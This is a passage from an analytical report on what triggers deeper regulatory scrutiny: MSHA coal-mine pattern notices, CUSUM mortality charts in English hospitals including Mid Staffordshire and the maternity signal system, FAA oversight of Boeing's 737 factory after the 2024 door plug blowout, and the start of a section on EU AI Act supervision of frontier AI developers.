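The reply seems stronger for a rule meant to prevent deaths, although it depends on inspectors citing violations accurately. Operators can still challenge the closures afterwards. MSHA gave the Affinity mine in West Virginia a pattern notice on 24 October 2013 and then issued several withdrawal orders. In 2015 a judge at the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission ruled in the government's favour.

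ISHN's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule* (2013) reported that the first screening under the new trigger led to notices for three mines. That is a small number, but MSHA had enforced none between 1977 and the Inspector General's report in 2010.

Some evidence suggests that mines improve when they are threatened with a notice, but it comes from the warnings that the 2013 rule abolished. At a congressional hearing in 2010, lawmakers cited MSHA data showing that serious violations fell by 72% after warning letters. The Inspector General found that 61 of 65 warned mines met one of the improvement targets at the next inspection. Two inspections later, 51 of 60 did.

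Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the warnings, as with ships after an unusually bad inspection. The ten mines that missed out on a warning because of the quota provide a rough comparison. The Inspector General could follow eight of them, and only three met a target at the next inspection. This suggests that warnings helped, but the group is tiny and managers chose which mines to leave out.

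MSHA also reported that violations and lost-time injuries fell considerably at mines it warned in 2010. The injury figures are weaker evidence because operators supply them. A mine with fewer violations isn't necessarily safe either, as Upper Big Branch had shown a few months earlier.

The trigger was still in force in August 2026. MSHA must review mines' records at least once a year under the eCFR's *§ 104.2 Pattern criteria*. A mine that crosses the thresholds just after one review could therefore go almost a year before its next review, although its operator could see the figures in the online tool within weeks.

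## English hospitals and running totals of deaths

Hospitals record deaths patient by patient, so a regulator can update its evidence after every operation instead of waiting for a yearly review like MSHA's. The CUSUM chart is a tool for doing this.

In England, NHS trusts provide most hospital care, and each trust runs one or more hospitals. The Healthcare Commission regulated the trusts until April 2009, when the Care Quality Commission (CQC) took over.

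### How a CUSUM chart works

Suppose 5% of patients normally die after a certain operation, and a regulator wants to know whether the rate at one hospital has doubled to 10%. A death is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each death adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to a running total. A survival is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each survival adds ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054, and it takes about 13 survivals to offset one death.

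The total starts at zero, and a survival can't take it below zero. Without this floor, a hospital with years of good results would build up a large negative total, and a later decline would have to cancel that out before anyone saw it. The chart alarms when the total reaches a limit, in this example 4.5, which seven deaths in a row would be enough to reach.

If the true rate is 10%, the total rises by an average of 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per patient. Dividing 4.5 by 0.0207 gives an average wait of roughly 220 patients. This ignores the resets, which shorten the wait, and the overshoot when the last death takes the total past the limit. Allowing for both, the average wait is about 180 patients. By then about 18 patients have died instead of the expected 9.

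If the true rate is still 5%, the total falls by an average of 0.0167 per patient and keeps returning to zero. Bad luck can still take it to the limit. A higher limit makes such false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay:

| Limit | Average patients before a false alarm (5% rate) | Average patients before a doubling is caught (10% rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1,300 | about 110 |
| 4.5 | about 6,500 | about 180 |
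| 6 | about 30,000 | about 255 |

With a limit of 4.5, a hospital that does 500 of these operations a year would have a false alarm about once every 13 years. A regulator watching 100 such hospitals would get about eight false alarms a year, and many more if it watched several kinds of operation at each one.

### A yearly count and a slow rise

The older approach is the control chart that Walter Shewhart designed for manufacturing. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (2018) explains that he advocated limits three standard deviations either side of the average, so that a point outside them suggests a special cause. In its basic form, the chart treats each point separately. A yearly threshold for deaths also treats each year separately, because the count restarts every January.

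At the hospital with 500 operations a year, a rule to investigate if 33 or more patients die in a year gives false alarms about as often as the CUSUM chart does.

| True death rate | Average patients before 33 deaths in a year trigger an investigation | Average patients before the CUSUM chart alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 7,500 | about 6,500 |
| 6% | about 1,600 | about 1,800 |
| 7% | about 750 | about 700 |
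| 8% | about 560 | about 390 |
| 10% | about 500 | about 180 |

If the death rate rises by one percentage point a year, the CUSUM chart has no real advantage at first. It is designed to detect a doubling, and its total rises on average only when the death rate is above 7.2%. At 6% or 7%, it signals an alarm only after a chance run of deaths. A chart designed to detect a rise to 7% would do only slightly better, because a small rise is hard to distinguish from chance with a few hundred patients.

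The CUSUM chart does much better when the rise is larger. It can signal in the middle of a year, and deaths in December still count in January. Unlike the two-in-five rule for batches of goods, it has no fixed window, so an old rejection or death counts until enough good results have cancelled it.

Both rules compare the hospital's death rate with an outside standard of 5%. A hospital whose rate doubled from 2% to 4% would look acceptable under either rule, unless the regulator used the hospital's own earlier rate as the expected one. The leakage limits at Davis-Besse had the same weakness.

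### Adjusting for sicker patients

Hospitals that take sicker patients have more deaths even if their care is good. Risk adjustment deals with this by giving each patient their own expected chance of death, based on things like age and diagnosis. Steiner and colleagues first proposed doing this in a CUSUM chart, and *Debate*, a discussion of ways to monitor surgeons, gives the formulas. If *p* is the patient's expected chance of death and *R* is the increase in the odds that the chart should detect, the scores are:

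- Death: ln(*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*))
- Survival: ln(1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*))

With *R* = 2, the death of a patient who had a 1% risk of dying adds 0.683 to the running total, and the death of a patient who had a 30% risk adds 0.431. Survival subtracts 0.010 for the low-risk patient and 0.262 for the high-risk patient. Surgeons therefore have less reason to avoid difficult cases than they would with a plain count of deaths.

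This works only if the hospital's records accurately describe how ill its patients were. A hospital that leaves illnesses out of its records will look worse than it is, and one that exaggerates them will look better.

### Bristol and Shipman

Statisticians could test running totals of deaths on two British medical scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an unusually high number of babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients over more than 20 years.

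Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, went back to the records of both, and of a group of surgeons who operated on adults' hearts. Their method adds up the same kind of scores as a CUSUM chart but does not reset at zero.

They found that the test could have raised an alarm about Bristol after the publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. The public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than at a typical unit. An alarm would have come too late for some of them, and it would have saved the others only if somebody had acted on it.

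For Shipman, the alarm could have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which doctors he was compared with. The police arrested him in 1998. Most of the 215 killings that a public inquiry attributed to him took place after 1985, so an alarm that year could have prevented many of them, and one in 1997 relatively few. Refining the formula probably could not have made as much difference as those 12 years.

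The adult heart surgeons showed no significant departure from expected results. This gives some reassurance about false alarms, but only from one group. The researchers also knew which two records to examine, whereas a regulator has to test thousands of doctors and separate the few real problems from the false alarms.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the same kind of test more broadly, to 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. Of 83 hospital-years, the test flagged six, at three hospitals, while the state's own public reports flagged five, at two. This suggests that the method doesn't produce too many alarms for a regulator to handle. The comparison was year by year, so it doesn't show how much time the method saves.

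### Mid Staffordshire

By 2007 English regulators were using running totals on live data. The Dr Foster Research Unit at Imperial College London ran cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts on hospital records and sent alerts when deaths in a particular group of patients were too high. The Healthcare Commission started its own programme that year to generate alerts and follow them up.

The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) describes how analysts handled an alert. They first checked whether data errors or sicker-than-average patients might explain it. If doubts remained, they asked the trust for information, and in many cases the answer satisfied them. They could escalate if the trust hadn't dealt with the concern or didn't seem to recognise it. The alert was therefore a permissive trigger, and escalation depended partly on the quality of the trust's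 explanation.

Mid Staffordshire set off seven alerts in five months:

| Date | Patients | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Operations on part of the small intestine | Dr Foster |
| August 2007 | Aneurysms of the aorta and other arteries | Dr Foster |
| August 2007 | Diabetes | Healthcare Commission |
| August 2007 | Peritonitis and intestinal abscess | Dr Foster |
| September 2007 | Epilepsy and convulsions | Healthcare Commission |
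| October 2007 | Repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm | Healthcare Commission |
| November 2007 | Other circulatory disease | Dr Foster |

The Commission calculated that the chance that all these alerts were false alarms was extremely small. Analysts then looked at the whole trust and found high mortality among emergency patients but not among those with planned admissions. Local people were also complaining about the quality of care. The Commission visited the trust twice before it opened a formal investigation in March 2008 (Kmietowicz, 2008, *Watchdog scrutinises apparently high death rates at NHS trust*).

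The investigation team interviewed more than 300 people, examined over 1,000 documents and reviewed the notes of 30 patients who had died. In many of those 30 cases, at least one part of the patient's care or monitoring had been unsatisfactory. In the emergency department, receptionists with no clinical training were assessing patients on arrival. Nurses in the assessment unit didn't know how to read the heart monitors, and staff sometimes turned them off. The trust was 120 nurses short, after cutting at least 150 posts to save money. Four more alerts arrived during the investigation.

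Deaths among emergency patients had been higher than expected since April 2003, more than four years before the first alert. The alert came late partly because the alert programmes were new. But the trust had bought Dr Foster's monitoring system in early 2006 and did not begin to monitor outcomes until Dr Foster's published guide gave it a poor rating in April 2007.

The regional health authority learned of the problem from the same guide and accepted the trust's explanation without examining it in detail. It told investigators that the trust's good ratings in the Commission's own annual assessment had reassured it. At Davis-Besse, a good reputation had similarly made inspectors less attentive to warning signs.

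### The claim that coding was to blame

Digital Health's *data recording may explain trusts high death rate* (2008) reported that the trust blamed its high death rate on an inadequate system for recording and clinical coding, the process by which staff turn doctors' notes into standard codes for illnesses and treatments. This was plausible, because a consultancy had found in 2007 that the trust was failing to record many of its patients' other illnesses. The trust's coding manager was on long-term sick leave, and the rest of the team worked part-time.

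Coding affects a hospital's standardised mortality ratio because risk adjustment uses the recorded illnesses to estimate how many deaths to expect. The ratio is the number of deaths divided by the number expected, multiplied by 100. If a hospital has 80 deaths and its codes imply that 63 were expected, its ratio is 127. If staff then record more illnesses and the expected number rises to 80, the ratio falls to 100, even though the same patients have died.

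The Commission therefore also looked at crude death rates, which don't use the codes at all. These are its figures for adults admitted as emergencies:

| Year | Mid Staffordshire, crude rate | England, crude rate | Mid Staffordshire, standardised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 7.8% | 5.7% | 145 |
| 2006/07 | 8.0% | 5.5% | 137 |
| 2007/08 | 8.1% | 5.3% | 127 |

The crude rate was 37% above the national rate in the first year and 53% above it in the last, yet the standardised ratio fell. The Commission explained that the trust had assigned more patients to high-risk groups in 2007/08, possibly because its coding had become more complete. Poor coding may well have inflated the earlier ratios, so the trust was probably partly right. But poor coding can't explain the crude rates or the excess that remained after the coding improved.

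Crude rates have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how ill patients are. A hospital with many elderly patients will have a high crude rate. At Mid Staffordshire the rate was high for patients both under and over 75, so age alone didn't explain it. The Commission also found a high death rate within 30 days of admission. This rate counts deaths wherever they occur, so sending dying patients home doesn't lower it as it would the in-hospital rate.

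The Commission rejected the coding explanation mainly because the trust offered little evidence for it. Other trusts sent more detailed analyses when they received alerts. A regulator can get such evidence by requiring the hospital to have outsiders re-code a sample of its records, much as MSHA audited mines' injury records.

Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* explains that an excess of deaths over the expected number isn't a count of avoidable deaths, and that only a review of each patient's notes can establish whether a death was avoidable. Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010) reported that the first inquiry into the Mid Staffs trust called for an independent group to examine how the NHS produced mortality statistics. The inquiry also said hospitals should use these statistics as a prompt to examine particular areas of care.

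Mid Staffordshire's ratios soon looked much better. In late 2009, Dr Foster's guide ranked the trust the ninth safest in England, the same year that regulators called its care "appalling" (Hawkes, 2010, *Patient coding and the ratings game*). Some of the improvement could have been real, because the trust had hired nurses and the Commission had seen early signs of lower emergency mortality. More complete coding would also have improved its position. The ratio alone can't show how much each contributed, or whether the coding was honest or meant to flatter the hospital.

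### Whether risk scores predict inspection results

Mid Staffordshire suggests that mortality alerts can find bad hospitals, but it is a single case, well known because the alerts proved right. Regulators need to know how their data perform across all hospitals. *Wisdom of patients* notes that the law requires the CQC to target its inspections by risk and that it faced a 13% budget cut by 2019.

From 2013 the CQC used a tool called Intelligent Monitoring, which drew on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, reports from whistle-blowers and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. For each indicator, a trust scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk. The CQC added up the scores, expressed the total as a percentage of the worst possible score and sorted trusts into six bands.

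*Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections between 2013 and 2015. The CQC had promised to inspect every trust whatever its score, so the results covered low-risk trusts as well as high-risk ones. Large specialist teams inspected each trust and rated it Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate.

| Band before inspection | Trusts inspected | Requires improvement or Inadequate |
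|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (higher risk) | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| 4 to 6 (lower risk) | 53 | 43 (81%) |

The trusts in the lower-risk bands did slightly worse. Griffiths and colleagues calculated that the bands were correct 47.6% of the time. About 80% of all the trusts did badly, so a regulator who assumed every trust was poor would have been right far more often.

The scores were somewhat better at identifying the worst trusts. Of the 27 trusts in the highest-risk band, 6 were rated Inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). But a regulator that inspected only the top band would have missed 7 of the 13 Inadequate trusts. With so few trusts, the difference between 22% and 9% could also be due to chance.

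The tool gave every indicator the same weight, which was probably a weakness. A trust with an elevated risk on three measures of mortality and nothing else would score 6 out of a possible 300, or 2%, which would put it in the lowest-risk band. Averaging can hide a serious problem in one department, whereas at Mid Staffordshire an alert about a single group of patients was enough for analysts to start asking questions.

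Griffiths and colleagues allow for other explanations. Inspectors' ratings may be unreliable, or may reflect things that no indicator measures. The CQC may also have used other information to bring forward some inspections and delay others, which could make the tool look better or worse than it was. An earlier Healthcare Commission tool had shown early signs of success, so a different score might still work.

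They suggested testing whether a better combination of indicators could predict the results of past inspections. If none could, they thought the CQC might do better to inspect every trust in turn or choose trusts at random, even if budget cuts meant longer gaps between visits. That makes sense when four trusts in five need improvement, because inspectors will find problems on most visits. Where poor performance is rare, as it seems to be among US reactors, inspectors making random visits would mostly find no problems.

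### The maternity signal system

The NHS now runs a CUSUM chart for every maternity unit in England through its Maternity Outcomes Signal System (MOSS). MOSS resulted from a report on poor care in East Kent, which called for a way to tell real signals from noise in maternity data. NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) announced the national rollout in December 2025. In autumn 2026, Weightmans' *Round-up Of Maternity And Neonatal Patient Safety Initiatives* (2026) listed MOSS among the measures the NHS had introduced over the past year. Children's heart surgery, the specialty of the Bristol scandal, also uses CUSUM charts.

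MOSS counts stillbirths at term and deaths within 28 days among babies born at term. Its designers chose these outcomes because they often result from poor care and seldom from known medical conditions. The data come from the notifications that units file for every birth, so a unit can't improve its figures by recording more illnesses. But the expected number of deaths depends only on the number of births and the national rate, so a unit could trigger a signal just because its mothers are at higher risk.

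Under the formula in NHS England's *Annex 4*, the chart adds the number of deaths in each period and subtracts a reference value *K*. The system is designed to detect a doubling of the expected number of deaths, so *K* is the expected number divided by ln 2, or 1.44 times the expected number. If a unit expects one death every two months, *K* is 0.72 a month. A month without a death lowers the total by 0.72, and a month with two deaths raises it by 1.28. The total will not keep rising for a unit that settles at 40% more deaths than expected, so a unit in slow decline can become considerably less safe before MOSS is likely to detect it.

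A total above the lower limit gives an amber signal, and one above the higher limit gives a red signal. What follows is mandatory:

- After any signal, the unit's leaders carry out a safety check of the labour ward, working with its staff. An executive of the trust must approve it within eight working days of the signal.
- After a red signal, somebody from outside the trust must also challenge the findings within that time.
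- The trust sends the completed check to regional officials even if it found nothing wrong. If it did find safety issues, its board discusses them in public.
- Regional officials can refer serious or unresolved issues to a national group that meets every six weeks.

The unit therefore judges itself first, and after an amber signal the trust can approve that judgement without an outsider testing it. Mid Staffordshire's response to its alerts shows why this could be a problem. But ward staff can start within hours, sooner than an outside team could.

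After a red signal, the total returns to zero so that the chart can detect another increase quickly. NHS England's *Annex 3* warns that the reset doesn't mean the problem has gone. De-escalation therefore depends on what the local safety reviews find, even if the chart shows no new signal.

NHS England set the amber limit so that a unit with a normal death rate would signal once in 20 periods on average, and the red limit so that it would signal once in 100. It tells users that an amber signal means a 95% chance that the increase is real, and a red signal 99%. The method doesn't support this, because those limits are based on how often normal units signal, not on the share of signals that are real.

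The chart plots a unit's running total of deaths by month. If the false-alarm rate applies to each month, 100 normal units would produce about five false amber signals a month. If deaths had truly doubled at two other units and both signalled in the same month, only two of the seven signals (29%) would be real. Frequent false alarms may be acceptable when the response is a short safety check, but staff who expect 95% of signals to be real could lose trust in the system.

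NHS England also reports that MOSS would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, where serious failures later came to light. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if false alarms arrive at random at the designed rate, a normal unit has about a 95% chance of at least one amber signal in five years and about a 45% chance of a red one. A stronger test would compare how early and how often MOSS would have signalled at those four trusts and at ordinary units over the same years.

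## Boeing's 737 factory and the 2024 door plug accident

Accidents caused by mistakes in aircraft factories are far too rare for a regulator to chart, unlike deaths in English hospitals. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, therefore audits how manufacturers build their planes. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. The FAA's records already contained 16 cases involving Boeing's procedure for removing parts, but the agency had dealt with them one at a time.

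### How the FAA oversees an aircraft maker

A manufacturer needs a production certificate from the FAA and can build only the models the FAA has authorised. It must also run a quality system with 15 elements, such as supplier control and inspection. FAA inspectors audit this system. Many audits cover a single part or process, and an audit every two years covers the whole system.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigated the 2024 accident. Its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), explains how the FAA plans its audits. Each year the FAA gives every production site a risk level, which determines the minimum number of audits. Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, will always get the highest level because of its output, its number of models and its use of outside suppliers, so bad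 audit results can't raise its level any further.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) began examining the FAA's oversight of Boeing in 2022. According to its report *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), FAA policy required only 18 audits a year for all of Boeing and its suppliers. The FAA did more than 300 in three years, over five times the minimum. But final assembly of the 737 alone involves more than 2,400 processes, and inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton in the year to September 2023.

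The FAA also delegates some of its work to a unit of Boeing employees. These employees can inspect finished planes and issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a plane is safe to operate.

Under a voluntary disclosure programme, the FAA gives up possible fines if a manufacturer promptly reports an accidental violation, stops it and fixes the cause. Boeing disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases the FAA handled in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The programme gives the FAA information its inspectors would probably never find, but it also means a long series of violations can go unpenalised.

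The FAA can respond more strongly on several grounds:

| Ground | Response |
|---|---|
| An inspector classes a finding as "systemic" | The manufacturer must find the root cause |
| A violation repeats an earlier one | Inspectors must begin administrative or legal enforcement |
| Two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX | In November 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for the model |
| Production problems on the 787 | In February 2022 the FAA did the same for that plane |
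| The 2024 accident | The FAA stopped Boeing from increasing 737 output |

The rule on repeat violations is a mandatory trigger and should have applied to Boeing's trouble with removed parts.

### The missing removal record

Some 737s have a panel called a door plug where other versions have an emergency exit. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upward and coming loose. On the plane used for Alaska Airlines flight 1282, the plug crept upward over 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. It then came off at about 14,800 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

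The plug's bolts were in place when the fuselage arrived at Renton. In September 2023 Boeing staff found faulty rivets beside the plug, and someone had to open the plug so that a supplier's workers could replace the rivets. Boeing's procedure required a removal record, which lists the steps for restoring the part and includes a final quality inspection. Someone had noted on 17 September that a removal would have to be written up first.

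Someone opened the plug the next morning without creating the record. The only door-team member with experience of this job was on leave. Someone, perhaps the same person, closed the plug during the second shift on 19 September, when no door-team members were on duty. Insulation then hid the place where the bolts should have been. None of the workers the NTSB interviewed said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

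The removal record works as an escalation trigger inside the factory because creating one leads to an inspection. But if the person who removes the part doesn't create a record, the quality inspectors have no sign that they need to check anything.

The procedure made mistakes likely because it was more than 50 pages long, linked to other instructions, and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023, often adding text to deal with the latest problem. On 24 July 2023, eight weeks before someone opened the plug, Boeing sent employees another reminder to document removals.

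### Sixteen cases, handled separately

From 2018 to 2023, Boeing disclosed nine compliance problems involving the removal procedure, and FAA inspectors found another seven. Half of the 16 came from the 737 line. They included unauthorised removals of fire extinguisher lines, incorrect rigging of escape slides and a wing panel that had come off in flight. Each time, Boeing proposed a correction and the FAA accepted it.

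Sixteen cases in six years is a small part of the FAA's work on Boeing. If the agency handled about 365 Boeing cases a year throughout that period, fewer than one in a hundred involved this procedure. Someone had to sort the cases by procedure to see the pattern, and the FAA's systems made this difficult:

- The system for managing violations had no easy way to find similar earlier cases, so inspectors relied on what they remembered.
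- The audit database recorded a process only if inspectors found something wrong with it, so the FAA could not work out how often a process failed.
- The FAA normally destroyed records of violations five years after closing a case.

The FAA's rule on repeat violations was mandatory, but inspectors had no reliable way of knowing when it applied. MSHA's screening of coal mines also had errors, but it used a computer to count violations.

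Inspectors also tended to class findings as "isolated", which meant Boeing did not have to look for their root cause. At the 737 factory, they recorded 107 findings about inspection and testing in three years and classed only three as systemic. One finding concerned faulty work instructions that Boeing used on every plane, yet the inspector classed it as isolated. DOT OIG blamed vague definitions, which didn't specify how often a problem had to occur to count as systemic.

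Even when the FAA asked for a root cause, it sometimes accepted a poor answer. At least three times, it accepted an explanation that blamed a supplier's "program mindset" and "institutionalized inertia". The resulting corrections changed the supplier's inspections but did not address the mindset.

The 787 had a similar problem. Boeing and its suppliers made 37 disclosures between 2019 and 2023 about gaps between fuselage sections and other manufacturing faults. Manufacturers are supposed to inspect an early example of each part to show that their process can produce it correctly. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed that only one of the seven fuselage sections had been fully inspected in this way. That section was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors.

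The NTSB learned from interviews that the FAA's inspectors knew the removal procedure had a history of problems. Perhaps they had become used to the problems, as staff at Davis-Besse had become used to boric acid. But the audit plan did not reflect what they knew. Inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, and none of the entries mentioned the removal procedure.

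The NTSB concluded that the FAA's surveillance, audit planning and record systems couldn't identify repeated problems with the procedure, and that this contributed to the accident. It recommended that the FAA change all three, keep records for longer than five years, and consider whether the previous year's corrections had worked before planning the next year's audits.

### What a simple count would have caught

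If the FAA had required a deeper inspection of any procedure involved in three cases within two years, the 737 line alone would have triggered one by the end of 2023. The line had eight cases in six years, so at least one of the three two-year periods in that span must have contained three or more. Counting cases from all of Boeing's production lines would probably have triggered the inspection years earlier.

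A three-case trigger might have produced a manageable number of false alarms. If about 730 cases in two years were scattered at random over the 6,800 final assembly processes for the 737 and 787, only about one process would reach three cases by chance. Real cases are less evenly spread, because a procedure that workers use every day will produce more of them than one they use once a month. A fairer rule would compare the number of cases with the number of removals, but it would need data on how often workers removed parts.

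As at Upper Big Branch, a count also leaves out problems that nobody detects. Nobody noticed the undocumented removal on the accident plane until investigators looked for it. Inspectors were also unlikely to see such work. DOT OIG found that they typically audited only during the first shift, Monday to Friday, and someone closed the plug during the second shift.

Firing the trigger might not have prevented the accident. Boeing had known about the problem for years and had begun a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023, but had not finished it by January 2024. Another intervention might only have led to a twelfth revision. Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that he doubted Boeing's systems could have prevented a similar accident even if workers had documented this removal and put the bolts back.

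The trigger would have helped most if it had led inspectors to watch removals on the factory floor and test whether workers could follow the procedure. The FAA's usual response, reviewing Boeing's proposed correction, had already failed repeatedly.

### A rising number of defects

In August 2023, a month before somebody opened the door plug, FAA officials asked their superiors to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request said the quality of Boeing's planes had steadily improved.

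That official's own data did not support the claim that quality had improved. DOT OIG fitted a trend line to the results of the FAA's final inspections of 737s from December 2020 to July 2023 and found that the average number of issues per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or nearly three over the whole period. The increase was too large to attribute to chance, though it might partly reflect inspectors getting better at spotting faults. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections.

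The FAA told DOT OIG that it had criteria for returning the authority but couldn't produce them. The managers behind the request also didn't know about open investigations into whether Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who inspect planes for the FAA. Boeing had reported 34 allegations of such pressure, and the FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days.

Senior officials had not approved the request when the accident happened. If they had, the FAA would have reduced its oversight while its own figures were getting worse.

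### The deeper inspection after the accident

The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day. Airlines found the door plug bolts in place on every plane they inspected. The missing bolts may therefore have been a one-off, but the failure to document removals had happened more than once. Calling a defect "isolated" can mislead because a rare defect can result from a common process failure.

According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*, the agency also halted the expansion of 737 MAX production in January 2024. It put more inspectors in the factory and ordered Boeing to write a comprehensive plan to fix its problems. The FAA planned to hire more than 15 extra inspectors for Boeing and its suppliers. Only five inspectors had been assigned to the 737 when the accident plane was in the factory.

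A special audit of the 737 line found problems with manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. Process control had also been the largest category in the previous year's routine audits, with 33 of the 68 alleged violations. The deeper inspection confirmed a weakness already visible in the FAA's records.

As part of its plan, Boeing chose six indicators and refined them with the FAA:

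- the share of employees who are proficient
- hours spent correcting faults that arrive from suppliers or Boeing's own parts factories
- parts shortages
- hours of rework per plane in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when a plane leaves the factory
- undetected faults per "ticketed" item

Each indicator has criteria that prompt Boeing to take corrective action. The indicators track conditions in which mistakes are likely, such as the inexperience and rework that preceded this accident. But an undocumented removal would barely affect them, and none counts repeated violations of the same procedure.

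Boeing now requires new members of the 737 door team to perform each task ten times under supervision. It also limited who can start a removal, and it no longer moves planes along the line with important work unfinished unless it has assessed the risk. Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems designed a door plug with extra devices to hold it in place and cords that leave removed bolts hanging in view. The new design probably protects better than another reminder would, because it doesn't depend on anyone creating a record.

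When the NTSB published its conclusions in June 2025, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and the FAA". The FAA replied that it had "fundamentally changed" how it oversees Boeing, CBS News reported. The FAA had already agreed to all 16 of DOT OIG's recommendations, including better tracking of repeated violations and measurable criteria for returning authority to Boeing.

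### Raising output in steps

The FAA capped production at 38 MAX planes a month and said it would not allow an increase until it was satisfied that quality had improved. Boeing had been building about 30 to 38 a month before the accident, so the cap didn't force it to slow down. But Boeing had thousands of orders waiting and wanted to return to earlier rates of more than 50 a month. The cap delayed income from those orders, which gave Boeing a strong reason to satisfy the FAA.

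| Date | 737 MAX planes per month |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Capped at 38 |
| October 2025 | 42 |
| May 2026 | Approval to move to 47 |
| Early 2027 | 52 planned |

Sources disagree about whether the cap remained after October 2025. A Reuters story summarised in Shafaqna's *Boeing's new step to boost production* (2026) says the FAA had removed it. A Bloomberg story in The Spokesman-Review, *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*, says output was still capped at 42 in May 2026. In either case, Boeing went through another FAA review before it raised output to 47.

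According to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*, Boeing first tested its production system at the new rate, and the FAA then held a final "capstone review". Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expects further increases of five planes a month, about six months apart. An FAA spokesperson said that inspectors had carried out "extensive reviews" of the production lines, but gave no defect rate or other pass mark.

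Raising the production rate in small steps limits the damage from a wrong decision and leaves time for problems to appear before the next increase. Six months may not be enough for a fault that stays hidden until a plane has flown many times. Going from 38 to 47 planes a month also leaves 19% less inspection time for each plane if the number of inspectors stays the same.

As Boeing speeds up production, it is also opening a fourth line in Everett, Washington, because Ortberg says Renton can't reach 57 planes a month with its current safety and quality processes. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reported that the FAA authorised production of the MAX 7 in August 2026 and of the larger MAX 10 in October. The NTSB criticised Boeing for hiring many inexperienced workers in 2022 without assessing the risk, and a new line could create the same problem.

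### Returning certificate authority

The FAA used a more specific test to decide whether Boeing could certify its own planes again. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) said the two had produced comparable quality findings over the previous eight months. Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes on 20 July.

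This comparison was much better evidence than the official's impression in 2023. Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's inspected planes from the same factories in the same months, so a large difference in their findings would have suggested that Boeing's inspectors were too lenient. But Boeing knew about the comparison and may have been more careful while it lasted.

The test was also better suited to common faults than to rare ones. At 42 planes a month in total, each side would have certified about 170 in eight months. If one plane in 200 had a serious hidden fault, each side would receive fewer than one such plane on average. Similar findings would also be weak evidence of whether quality is good enough, since both sides could be finding too many faults or missing the same ones.

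The accident plane shows the limits of a final inspection. Only the FAA could certify 737 MAX planes in 2023, so one of its employees must have certified this one while the bolts were missing behind the insulation. That supports the FAA's main argument for returning the task to Boeing, that FAA inspectors can do more good earlier in manufacturing.

The FAA says it will keep inspectors in Boeing's factories and continue to monitor quality trends. But it didn't specify in its July release how many defects would cause Boeing to lose the authority again. The agency's promised oversight improvements had target dates as late as March 2028, so it reduced its checks on finished planes before the last of them was due.

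## What can trigger a deeper look at a frontier AI developer today

The FAA could cap Boeing's output because a manufacturer needs the agency's certificate to build planes. A frontier AI developer needs no certificate to train a model, so anyone who wants to examine the developer closely needs another legal power or the developer's consent. At the end of 2026, those legal powers came mainly from the European Union's AI Act and a few American state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI also consented to outside assessors that autumn, on very different terms.

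### Routine supervision under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

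Routine oversight consists mostly of paperwork. Developers must keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. If a model carries systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives developers one way to meet these duties. Those who sign it send the AI Office a safety report on each new model with systemic risk, and normally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months. Between full evaluations, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they define themselves, for example by elapsed time or amount of training. Reaching a trigger point doesn't bring in an inspector.

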